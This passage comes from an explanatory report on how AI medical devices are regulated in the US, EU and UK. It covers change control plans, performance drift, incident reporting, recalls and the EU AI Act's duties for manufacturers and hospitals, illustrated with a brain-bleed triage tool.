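The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device manufacturers and developers of foundation models, supports using the two axes to guide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using them to create new device classes. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries rather than the risk. It also wants worked examples, because two manufacturers could place similar products differently on the axes. The report-drafting software in the table above shows that this concern is justified.

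The Chamber would replace general claims of "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. It also objects to assuming that a product is riskier because patients use it. That objection is fair for software that prepares questions for an appointment, because a doctor will see the patient before any change in treatment, but it is much weaker for software that tells a patient alone at home to change a dose that night.

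Many of these disagreements predate the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that in January 2025 AdvaMed, a lobby group for device manufacturers, argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA later asked how to monitor AI devices in general, patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and companies opposed new requirements.

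### Products that are moving ahead

Companies are bringing generative AI devices to the FDA without waiting for new rules. The agency has given breakthrough designations to RecovryAI, for a chatbot that supports patients recovering from surgery, and to Cognita, for software that drafts radiology reports. A breakthrough designation does not permit a company to sell its device.

Under a pilot programme called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), the FDA can choose not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, for selected digital products that help people manage chronic conditions. During this time, the manufacturer collects and reports data from patients who use the product. One participant is Limbic, which makes AI software for mental health care.

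TEMPO therefore tests, on a small scale, the exchange the discussion paper raises. It could produce evidence from ordinary care that a company would struggle to obtain in a premarket study. That evidence will be much stronger where the manufacturer includes a comparison group, because otherwise nobody can tell how many of the patients who report feeling better would have improved without the product. A clinician who offers a patient a TEMPO product should explain that the FDA has allowed its use in the pilot but has not yet authorised it.

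## Updates, monitoring, incident reports and recalls

The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. But AI devices often change. The manufacturer may retrain the model, or a hospital's patients and equipment may change so that even an unmodified model no longer performs as it did in testing.

### Performance drift

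Performance drift is a change in a model's accuracy after release because patients, equipment or practice differ from those in its tests. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms. One is covariate shift, a change only in the mix of patients. This would happen with the brain-bleed tool if a hospital opened a clinic for older people, whose scans show more of the calcium deposits that can look like blood.

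Concept drift is a change in the relationship between patients' characteristics and the condition the model predicts. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they are worried about a patient, so a sepsis score counts the order as a warning sign. If the hospital starts ordering the test for every admission, the order will no longer indicate higher risk, and the score will raise more false alarms.

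Drift produces no error message. If a new scanner reduced the brain-bleed tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the tool would miss 20 bleeds in every 100 instead of 10, but a single miss wouldn't reveal the change. Even counting misses may not help a small site. The outpatient clinic described earlier, with 20 bleeds in 1,000 scans, would see about four misses instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

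The FDA's 2025 guidance on AI devices, still a draft, discusses monitoring plans to detect drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Manufacturers must investigate complaints and report certain events, but most do not have to keep measuring a cleared device's accuracy in hospitals. A later section covers checks that hospitals can run themselves.

### What a change control plan contains

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness. For smaller changes, it only has to keep a record in its quality system. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) covers significant changes that the manufacturer can describe in advance. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission.

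Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends three parts, which FDA's December 2024 version of the same guidance also sets out:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will make the change, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come.
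- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against pass marks set in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and then considers all the changes together.

Under the protocol, the manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. The comparison with the original stops a series of small declines from adding up unnoticed. If a version fails because of the planned change itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

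Changes made under a predetermined change control plan must stay within the device's intended use, and generally within its indications. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the FDA's examples for a skin-lesion tool. The maker could use a plan to add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification, but not to add thermal imaging or offer the tool to patients.

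An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. A manufacturer that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission, and selling the altered device without one may be illegal.

**Example – Two changes to the brain-bleed tool**

The tool keeps flagging calcium deposits as blood. Under its plan, the manufacturer may retrain the model on more scans of older adults and release the result if sensitivity is at least 90% and specificity at least 96%. The test scans must come from hospitals that supplied no training data. The new version reaches 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, so the manufacturer releases it and tells its customers. In the emergency department described earlier, false flags fall from 45 to 27 per 1,000 scans.

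The manufacturer then wants to offer the tool for use in children. The plan does not list this change, and the device's indications cover only adults, so the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) with evidence from children's scans.

If retraining had instead produced a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%, the manufacturer could not have released that version under the plan, even though some hospitals might have welcomed fewer false positives.

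*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a type of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The company kept each patient's data entirely in either the training set or the test set.

A plan can also allow software to update itself or adapt to one hospital, so two hospitals that bought the same product could end up with different models. In *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), King & Spalding doubts that the policy supports continuous learning, because the manufacturer must still validate the entire device after each change. The law firm sees this requirement as a barrier for its clients, but it is a useful safeguard for clinicians because without it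 the model could change between one patient and the next with nobody checking the new version.

The law also requires another company that uses the device as a 510(k) predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one updated under the plan. The updated version can become a predicate only after going through its own 510(k).

### What users are told, and how many devices have a plan

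The FDA recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that a device has a plan for changes and that updates may affect its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe the change, the supporting data and the device's current performance. The public summary should list the planned changes and explain how users will be told about them.

The accuracy figures in a 510(k) summary apply to the version that the FDA reviewed, which may not be the version the hospital uses. A radiologist who wants current figures should ask the vendor for the version number and the release notes.

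Few new AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a much higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). Those 28 would be nearly two-thirds of the plans Dabek's team found in three years, so the two teams probably identified plans differently.

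Dabek's team called the low uptake a missed opportunity but could not identify the barriers. One likely barrier is that, before selling the product, a company must know which improvements it will want and how it will test them.

About a quarter of the 43 plans had no reported arrangement for notifying users. Of the rest, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, but only 33% used a notice in the software. Radiologists seldom reread the instructions for a tool they use every day, so many could miss an update announced only there.

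### What to report after an incident

The FDA's Medical Device Reporting rule places duties on manufacturers, importers and "user facilities". User facilities include hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient diagnostic centres, but not doctors' offices.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | A death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
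| Hospital | A serious injury of the same kind | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A summary of the year's reports | FDA | 1 January |
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Events that need action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
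| Individual clinician or patient | Any suspected problem, including a near miss | FDA, through its MedWatch programme | None (voluntary) |

A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. The hospital's deadline runs from the day its medical staff learn of the event, so the hospital can miss it if a doctor doesn't pass the information on. An event is reportable if the information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed, even without proof that the device was at fault, and a user's error counts as a contribution. Submitting a report is not an admission that the device or any person caused the harm.

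If the man with the missed bleed in the first section had died, and his place in the queue might have contributed, the hospital would have had to tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. If the radiologist had opened his scan in time to prevent any harm, the hospital would not have had to report the miss, but the radiologist could still have reported it voluntarily. A useful report gives the software version, the scanner model and what the tool displayed, which the manufacturer will need to reproduce the problem.

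### Why missed diagnoses seldom become device reports

The brain-bleed tool misses some bleeds even when it works as the manufacturer described, so staff may reasonably conclude that nothing malfunctioned. Babic and colleagues argue that the FDA's idea of a malfunction, which came from a system built for hardware such as stents and hip implants, fits AI poorly. Drift, bias against one group of patients, and poor accuracy on rare diseases do not fit that idea easily because each is a pattern across many patients rather than a fault in one device.

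Clinicians often don't notice when an AI triage tool misses a finding. A broken infusion pump sounds an alarm or stops, but a triage tool that misses a bleed leaves the scan in its original place in the reading queue. If the radiologist finds the bleed an hour later, the delay looks like the result of a busy night. If the radiologist misses it too, the hospital will probably investigate the radiologist rather than the tool.

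Cause is also hard to prove. A patient with a large bleed might have died even with an immediate diagnosis, and a doctor who is unsure whether the delay mattered may not think to report it.

### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA publishes incident reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Babic and colleagues searched it for AI devices cleared through a 510(k) and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 devices. Manufacturers had classified 857 reports (91%) as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both deaths, the family member who contacted the company either said the device was not involved or gave no sign that it was.

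Two products account for 594 of the reports (63%). One identifies microbes in laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Most of the reports describe misidentified microbes or incorrect glucose readings, which are faults that someone can notice and check. The article also states that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four most-reported product types in its table account for only 82%.

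Triage software, which includes the brain-bleed tool, had two reports in 14 years. Such tools miss roughly one positive scan in ten, so the database must omit nearly all of their misses. Most probably did no harm, because a radiologist read the scan soon afterwards, but this cannot be checked from the database.

The reports also lack basic facts. The location of the event was missing from all of them, the date from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%. For devices in general, the date was missing from 22% of reports and the occupation from 13%. Without a location, nobody can tell whether a problem is confined to one hospital.

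The number of reports is a poor measure of a product's safety. Babic and colleagues note that nobody knows how often each device is used, and that the two products with the most reports may simply have diligent manufacturers. Researchers also struggle to find the relevant reports because device naming systems have no codes specific to AI, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. If a clinician searches MAUDE and finds nothing about a tool, that is not evidence that the tool is safe.

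### Recalls, and why the software usually stays in place

Under FDA rules, a recall is a company's removal or correction of a product that violates the law. A correction means repairing, modifying, relabelling or inspecting the product where it is. Companies can usually correct software with a patch or new instructions without removing it, so a hospital may keep using a recalled program on the same computer. The FDA ranks recalls by the danger to health, and class I is the most serious. Device classes run the other way, with class I the lowest risk.

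A patch corrects only future results, so if a program has been measuring tumours wrongly for six months, the hospital still has to decide which patients' earlier measurements need checking.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the FDA's list of AI devices to its recall database in November 2024 for their *JAMA Health Forum* letter, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Ren and colleagues followed a largely overlapping group of devices to the end of August 2024. An earlier section gives their recall rates for devices with and without a clinical study.

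| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recall events came within a year of clearance | Half of the recalled devices were recalled within 458 days |
| Commonest problem | Diagnostic or measurement errors (109 of 182 recall events) | Problems with how people used the device (reported for 12 of the 43) |
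| Link with missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Risk 1.39 times as high when information about a clinical study was missing (95% credible interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

The three extra months in the study by Lee and colleagues are unlikely to explain 17 more recalled devices, so the teams probably matched devices to recalls differently. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency could not confirm the numbers from Lee's team.

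Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recall events occurred in a device's first year, a share they put at about twice the rate for all 510(k) devices. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event, an average of three per recalled device, so one fault in several related products could count several times. About 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Of the 182 events, 108 were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

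The evidence that clinical testing prevents recalls is suggestive but weaker than the figure of 2.8 implies. Ren and colleagues found a much smaller association, with an interval that includes no effect. They still report an increased risk because they had decided in advance that an 80% probability of one was enough, a lower threshold than researchers usually set.

Hardware may explain part of the link between a lack of published clinical studies and recalls. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone software. A company that adds AI to a scanner may publish no clinical study of the AI, and may later recall the scanner for an unrelated reason. Lee and colleagues adjusted for medical specialty, year and type of company, but not for whether a device included hardware. Hardware could also help explain why publicly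 traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee's team tentatively linked that pattern to pressure from investors for faster launches.

Of the 43 recalled devices in the data from Ren and colleagues, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice in the 18 European countries they searched. Manufacturers may have found some of those faults through their own testing, which would be a good sign, but a hospital that watched only the public databases would not have known about them.

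### The dispute over new powers

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify what changes to its legal powers it would need to oversee AI devices as it thinks best, and report them to Congress. In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in ordinary use, with comments due in December. As described earlier, patients wanted stronger reporting and companies opposed new requirements.

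Congress then ordered a report from the FDA as part of the agency's appropriations for the 2026 fiscal year. The FDA had 90 days after the appropriations passed to assess its existing powers and identify any changes it needed to oversee the performance and safety of AI devices after deployment. The Congressional Research Service described this order in June 2026 but did not mention a completed report.

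Opponents of new powers say existing law is flexible enough. The FDA can already order studies after sale for certain class II and III devices, include monitoring in the special controls for a type of device, and set performance requirements in a change control plan. The Congressional Research Service also cites the procedure for exempting class II devices from premarket notification as an example of flexibility. This example gives the argument little support here, because an exemption reduces review before sale without improving monitoring afterwards.

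Supporters of new powers can point to the gaps in MAUDE. Babic and colleagues consider improving the reporting system or replacing it with a different kind of regulation. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data, which would give companies a strong reason to keep measuring accuracy. Congress would probably have to change the law to allow this for ordinary 510(k) devices.

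The FDA could fix some of the problems without new legislation, for example by adding AI-specific codes and asking for the software version in every report. Detecting drift is harder, because someone has to compare the device's output with the correct diagnosis in many patients. Hospitals hold those records, so a new duty on manufacturers would achieve little unless hospitals also agreed or were required to share data.

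For now the FDA is relying on guidance, which is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, include finalising the January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and drafting guidance on generative AI.

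## The rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

In the European Union (EU), the manufacturer of an AI medical device above the lowest risk class must satisfy a notified body rather than a central agency like the FDA. Notified bodies are independent organisations that national authorities designate to assess devices. Once the notified body is satisfied, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it in every member state. These rules come from the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021. A second law, the AI Act, will add duties for manufacturers and hospitals from August 2028. The United Kingdom has its own system.

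### Which software is a device, and in which class

The MDR definition of a device explicitly includes software and covers prediction and prognosis as well as diagnosis and treatment. As in the United States, whether a product is a device depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. But the EU has no equivalent of the Cures Act exclusion for decision support that a doctor can check. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses. The guideline-based drug recommender described earlier is therefore probably a device in the EU, though it probably isn't one in the United States.

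Rule 11 of the MDR sorts software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. The examples come from non-binding guidance by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities.

| What the software does | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Ranking chemotherapy options for a patient |
| The same, where a decision could cause serious deterioration or surgery | IIb | Detecting an abnormal heartbeat to guide a doctor's diagnosis |
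| The same, where a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration | III | Diagnosing acute stroke from images to decide treatment |
| Monitors the body's processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | – |
| Any other medical purpose | I | Calculating fertile days for someone trying to conceive |

Manufacturers certify most class I software themselves. Classes IIa, IIb and III need a notified body.

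The rules for hospitals that build their own models are clearer in the EU than in the United States. The MDR lets a hospital make and use a device without a notified body if it meets certain conditions. For example, there must be no equivalent product on the market that meets its patients' needs equally well, and the hospital must not transfer the device to another organisation.

### The brain-bleed tool in Europe

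The first difficulty is deciding the tool's class. A delayed diagnosis of a brain bleed can kill, so a literal reading of Rule 11 points to class III. Under the guidance, the class also depends on how much the software's output influences care. Triage counts as guiding the next step rather than making the diagnosis, which points to class IIb even in an emergency. Class IIb is therefore more likely, but if the manufacturer and its notified body disagreed, a national authority would decide.

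The notified body next audits the manufacturer's quality management system and examines its technical documentation. For class IIb software, it may examine only a representative product from a group, so a product can be certified without an assessor having read its documentation.

The documentation must include a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer gathers and assesses the evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. For software, the guidance divides this into three questions:

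- Is the software's output scientifically linked to the condition?
- Does the software produce that output accurately and reliably?
- Does the output give clinically useful results in the intended patients and setting?

A study on stored scans, like the one mlHealth 360 ran for Scaida, could help answer the last two questions. The MDR does not generally require a new clinical trial for class IIb software. If the tool were in class III, the manufacturer would normally have to run a clinical investigation unless it could justify relying on existing data.

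A manufacturer may use another device's data only if it shows that the two devices are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent and that it has sufficient access to that data. Competitors rarely share such data, so the long chains of predicate devices found in the United States are harder to build in Europe.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the tool | The FDA | A notified body that the manufacturer chooses and pays |
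| Class | II | Probably IIb |
| Main test | Substantial equivalence to a predicate | The MDR's safety and performance requirements, supported by a clinical evaluation |
| Published evidence | A 510(k) summary | No summary required for this class |
| How long the decision lasts | No fixed expiry | Up to five years, then renewal |
| Significant changes | New 510(k), unless a change control plan covers them | Notified body's approval |

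The European test is more demanding in principle because the manufacturer must justify the device on its own evidence. But clinicians can find out less about the device, because the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices. A European radiologist who wants the kind of information in Scaida's 510(k) summary may have to ask the vendor, or look up the FDA summary if the company also sells in the United States.

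A four-digit number beside the CE mark identifies the notified body, and a mark without a number usually means that the manufacturer certified the product itself. Some older software still carries a mark obtained under the weaker rules that applied before 2021, because transitional arrangements allow its sale until the end of 2028 if the manufacturer meets certain conditions.

Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data and, for class IIb, update a safety report at least once a year. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The MDR requires member states to encourage reports from health professionals and patients, but unlike the US rules, it does not itself require hospitals to report. Some countries have made reporting compulsory.

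### When a device is also a high-risk AI system

The AI Act applies to AI in every sector and places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device is high-risk if the AI is either the device itself or a safety component of it, and if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices meet both conditions. The brain-bleed tool meets both conditions whether it belongs in class IIb or class III.

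The European Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 to approve changes to the AI Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The EU made the changes in July through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), and they took effect on 27 July.

The amended text narrows the meaning of "safety component". AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger someone. This could exempt a scanner feature that fills in the operator's worklist. The change does not exempt stand-alone diagnostic software, which is the device itself and not a component of one.

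The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the European Union text, technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to the other main group of high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use in its Annex III.

The duties apply to a device first sold before 2 August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Later units of the same unchanged model are also exempt.

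**Example – Two purchases in 2029**

A private hospital buys an AI tool for brain bleeds in 2029. The manufacturer first sold that model in the EU in March 2028 and has not changed its design, so neither the manufacturer nor the hospital has the Act's high-risk duties for it. A second private hospital buys a competitor's tool that came onto the market in January 2029. That hospital and the competitor both have the high-risk duties for that tool.

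Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. The Act does not define a public authority, so the exemption for older products may not last for public hospitals.

This exemption spares hospitals from replacing working software, but it gives manufacturers a reason to delay improvements. Retraining a model to reduce false flags could count as a significant change, and the full set of duties would then apply.

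### What the manufacturer must do

The AI Act calls the manufacturer a "provider". The table applies the Act's main technical requirements to the brain-bleed tool. The last column gives a judgement of how far the MDR already covers each requirement.

| Requirement | What it means for the tool | Already in the MDR? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Analyse the harm from missed bleeds and false flags, and reduce it | Largely |
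| Data governance | Use relevant, sufficiently representative scans and check them for bias | Only indirectly |
| Technical documentation | Describe how the tool works and how the company tested it | Largely |
| Automatic logs | Record events so that someone can trace a failure | Not in this detail |
| Information for hospitals | State accuracy, known limitations and how to interpret a flag | Partly |
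| Human oversight | Let a radiologist understand the tool's limits, ignore its output and stop it | Partly |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist errors and attacks | Largely |

The oversight requirement names automation bias. A manufacturer must design the product so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of this risk, and a warning in the manual may not be enough.

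The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the device assessment, so the manufacturer does not need a separate AI Act certificate. The manufacturer can also use one quality management system for both the AI Act and device law. Notified bodies that already assess devices may check the AI requirements under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

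Manufacturers report deaths and injuries under the MDR. They file additional reports under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination against a group of patients.

The AI Act, like the FDA's approach to change control plans, lets manufacturers plan some updates in advance. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that a "substantial modification" excludes changes foreseen in the original assessment. Manufacturers must still satisfy the MDR's rules on changes, so a plan accepted under one law is not automatically accepted under the other.

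### What a hospital must do

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. If a radiologist is employed by a hospital, the deployer will normally be the hospital, while a doctor who runs a private practice may be a deployer personally. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out deployers' duties.

| Duty | What a hospital might do for the brain-bleed tool |
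|---|---|
| Follow the instructions for use | Send it only adults' scans from compatible scanners |
| Assign human oversight | Name radiologists with the training and authority to override or stop it |
| Check input data under its control | Test the tool again after changing scanner settings |
| Monitor the system | Tell the manufacturer about an unusual run of false flags |
| Act on danger | Suspend use and tell the manufacturer and authorities if the tool may pose a serious risk |
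| Report serious incidents | Tell the manufacturer immediately, then the authorities |
| Keep logs under its control | Store them for at least six months, or longer if other law requires |
| Inform staff | Tell affected workers and their representatives before use begins |

US device law lets a radiologist use a tool intended for adults on a child's scan, but from August 2028 an EU hospital will have to take measures to prevent use outside the tool's instructions. The same decision could then put the hospital in breach, even if the radiologist had a good clinical reason. The AI Act contains no general exception for such cases.

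The AI Act requires hospitals to tell patients about AI only for some systems. The duty to inform people about AI that helps to make decisions about them and the right to an explanation of certain decisions both apply to the uses listed in Annex III. Most AI medical devices are instead classed as high-risk under the Act's route for regulated products, so these provisions generally do not cover them. National health law or data protection law may still require a hospital to tell its patients.

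The brain-bleed tool may be an exception. Annex III includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", and a program that reorders the scans of emergency patients looks like one. But the tool ranks images for a radiologist and does not decide which patient a doctor sees first. Under the 2026 amendment, a device can fall into both groups, and its manufacturer must then follow the device assessment procedure. The amendment does not specify which start date applies. A cautious hospital would prepare for December 2027 and tell patients about the tool.

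A hospital can also become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a hospital that set up a general chatbot to diagnose its patients could take on a manufacturer's duties under both laws. The chatbot's developer would normally have to supply technical information and access, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

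Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For large organisations, the higher of the two is the maximum. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

### Article 4 and staff training

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems, including scribes and chatbots that are not medical devices. Under the original text, organisations had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The 2026 amendment replaced that text, and the table gives the operative wording of the new first paragraph.

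| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Who has the duty | "Providers and deployers of AI systems" |
| What they must do | "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Whose literacy | "their staff and other persons" handling "the operation and use of AI systems on their behalf" |
| What to take into account about staff | "their technical knowledge, experience, education and training" |
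| What to take into account about use | "the context the AI systems are to be used in" |
| Whom else to consider | "the persons or groups of persons on whom" the organisation will use the systems |
| Limit | No duty "to guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |

The change from ensuring AI literacy to supporting its development makes the duty easier to meet. A hospital that offers suitable training has a good argument that it has complied, even if some doctors learn little from it. The wording about context still matters, since a general talk on chatbots would do little for a radiologist who uses a triage tool. The EU said it made the change because a strict duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones.

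Article 26 will be stricter for high-risk devices. A hospital will have to assign people with the necessary competence and training to oversee the brain-bleed tool, so offering them a course will not be enough if they still cannot do the job. A later section describes courses offered in response to these duties.

### The argument over two sets of rules

Device manufacturers did not want to be subject to two sets of rules. According to Taylor Wessing, European and German trade associations campaigned to put all the AI requirements in the device regulations. The European Parliament proposed something close to this during the negotiations, but the final compromise kept medical devices under both laws.

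By contrast, the 2026 amendment exempted machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

The industry's case is strongest where the two laws require the same work. A company that has already analysed the risk of missed bleeds gains nothing by describing that risk again in another format, and small companies have the fewest staff to do it. A panel reported in RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* also favoured a simpler framework for health care products.

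The EU answers that the AI Act complements the device rules because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. The comparison of requirements above partly supports this, since the MDR has no detailed rules on the make-up of training data. That gap matters, given how few US summaries describe the patients used in testing.

TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, opposes taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September against a "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit) in the shadow of the device reform. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from independent checks and would lose business if the law required fewer of them, but less independent checking could still let more faulty devices through.

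Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it will limit because device law already gives equal or better protection. This could remove much of the duplication without losing the rules on data. However, the deadline leaves companies only a year to adapt before the duties begin, and until the Commission acts they have to plan for both laws in full.

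The Commission can use this power for most of the manufacturer's duties, but not for hospitals' duties under Article 26, which will apply whatever the Commission decides.

### The plan to revise the device regulations

The question is open again because the EU is also revising the device regulations. The Commission proposed the revision on 16 December 2025, after an evaluation found that the current rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, *Medical devices*, 2026). The main proposed changes include an end to fixed five-year recertification, predictable timelines for notified bodies, special routes for breakthrough devices, and a lower class for certain products (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*).

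MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device manufacturers, supports the overall direction and says that measures such as open-ended certificates and simpler change control would keep safety high. Whether they would depends on what replaces the five-year renewal. A fixed renewal is a crude check on software that may change every few months, and regular monitoring data would be more useful. If nothing replaces it, a notified body will have one fewer occasion to check whether a model still works.

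The proposal would also rewrite Rule 11, so that some software now in class IIa could move to class I. The manufacturer could then certify that software without a notified body. The software would also no longer meet the second condition for a high-risk AI system, which could remove the AI Act's high-risk duties. The brain-bleed tool would probably still need a notified body, because its errors can kill.

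For devices that stay in the higher classes, the proposal would directly change the link to the AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) mentions in its full title an amendment to the Act's list of product laws. Taylor Wessing explains that device law would become the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules* describes the aim as uniform and coherent rules for devices that contain AI.

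If medical devices joined machinery on the list of products that the AI Act mostly leaves to their own laws, the change would affect hospitals as well as manufacturers. Article 26, which sets the duties of deployers such as hospitals, would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the machinery precedent suggests that those duties might not reappear elsewhere. The AI requirements that the Commission must copy into the machinery rules cover design, quality management, logs and monitoring by the manufacturer, but not the deployer's duties. The MDR mainly regulates manufacturers, so the EU could lose its new rules on oversight and monitoring in hospitals unless lawmakers add them to device law.

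Parliament's public health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* that the committee had adopted its position. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

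The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 8 December. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* welcomed some of it but again objected to fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. It suggested offering lighter and cheaper assessments to manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lowering the requirements for everyone.

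Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text. Until they do, the current Rule 11 applies and medical devices remain under both laws. A hospital preparing for August 2028 should therefore plan to meet Article 26, while checking whether the reform removes devices from the article's scope before then.

### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before the MDR took effect. Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. A British company must comply with the EU's AI Act when selling an AI medical device in the EU, but the Act does not govern hospitals in Great Britain.

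The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Manufacturers must register each device with the MHRA before selling it in Great Britain, and foreign manufacturers must also appoint a UK representative. The MHRA records who makes the device and what type it is, but does not normally test it or review its clinical evidence at that stage. Registration is therefore not approval, and clinicians can learn little from the MHRA's public register about how well a device works.

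Either a CE mark or the UK's own UKCA mark shows that a device conforms to the rules. Great Britain accepts devices certified under the MDR until 30 June 2030, and the MHRA has proposed accepting them indefinitely. An EU-certified brain-bleed tool can therefore go on sale in Britain without a second assessment.

The older rules for companies that use only the British route place much medical software in class I, where manufacturers certify their own products. The MHRA plans to move some of this software into higher classes. In the meantime, a hospital should ask about a product's mark and class, because two similar products may have had very different levels of scrutiny.

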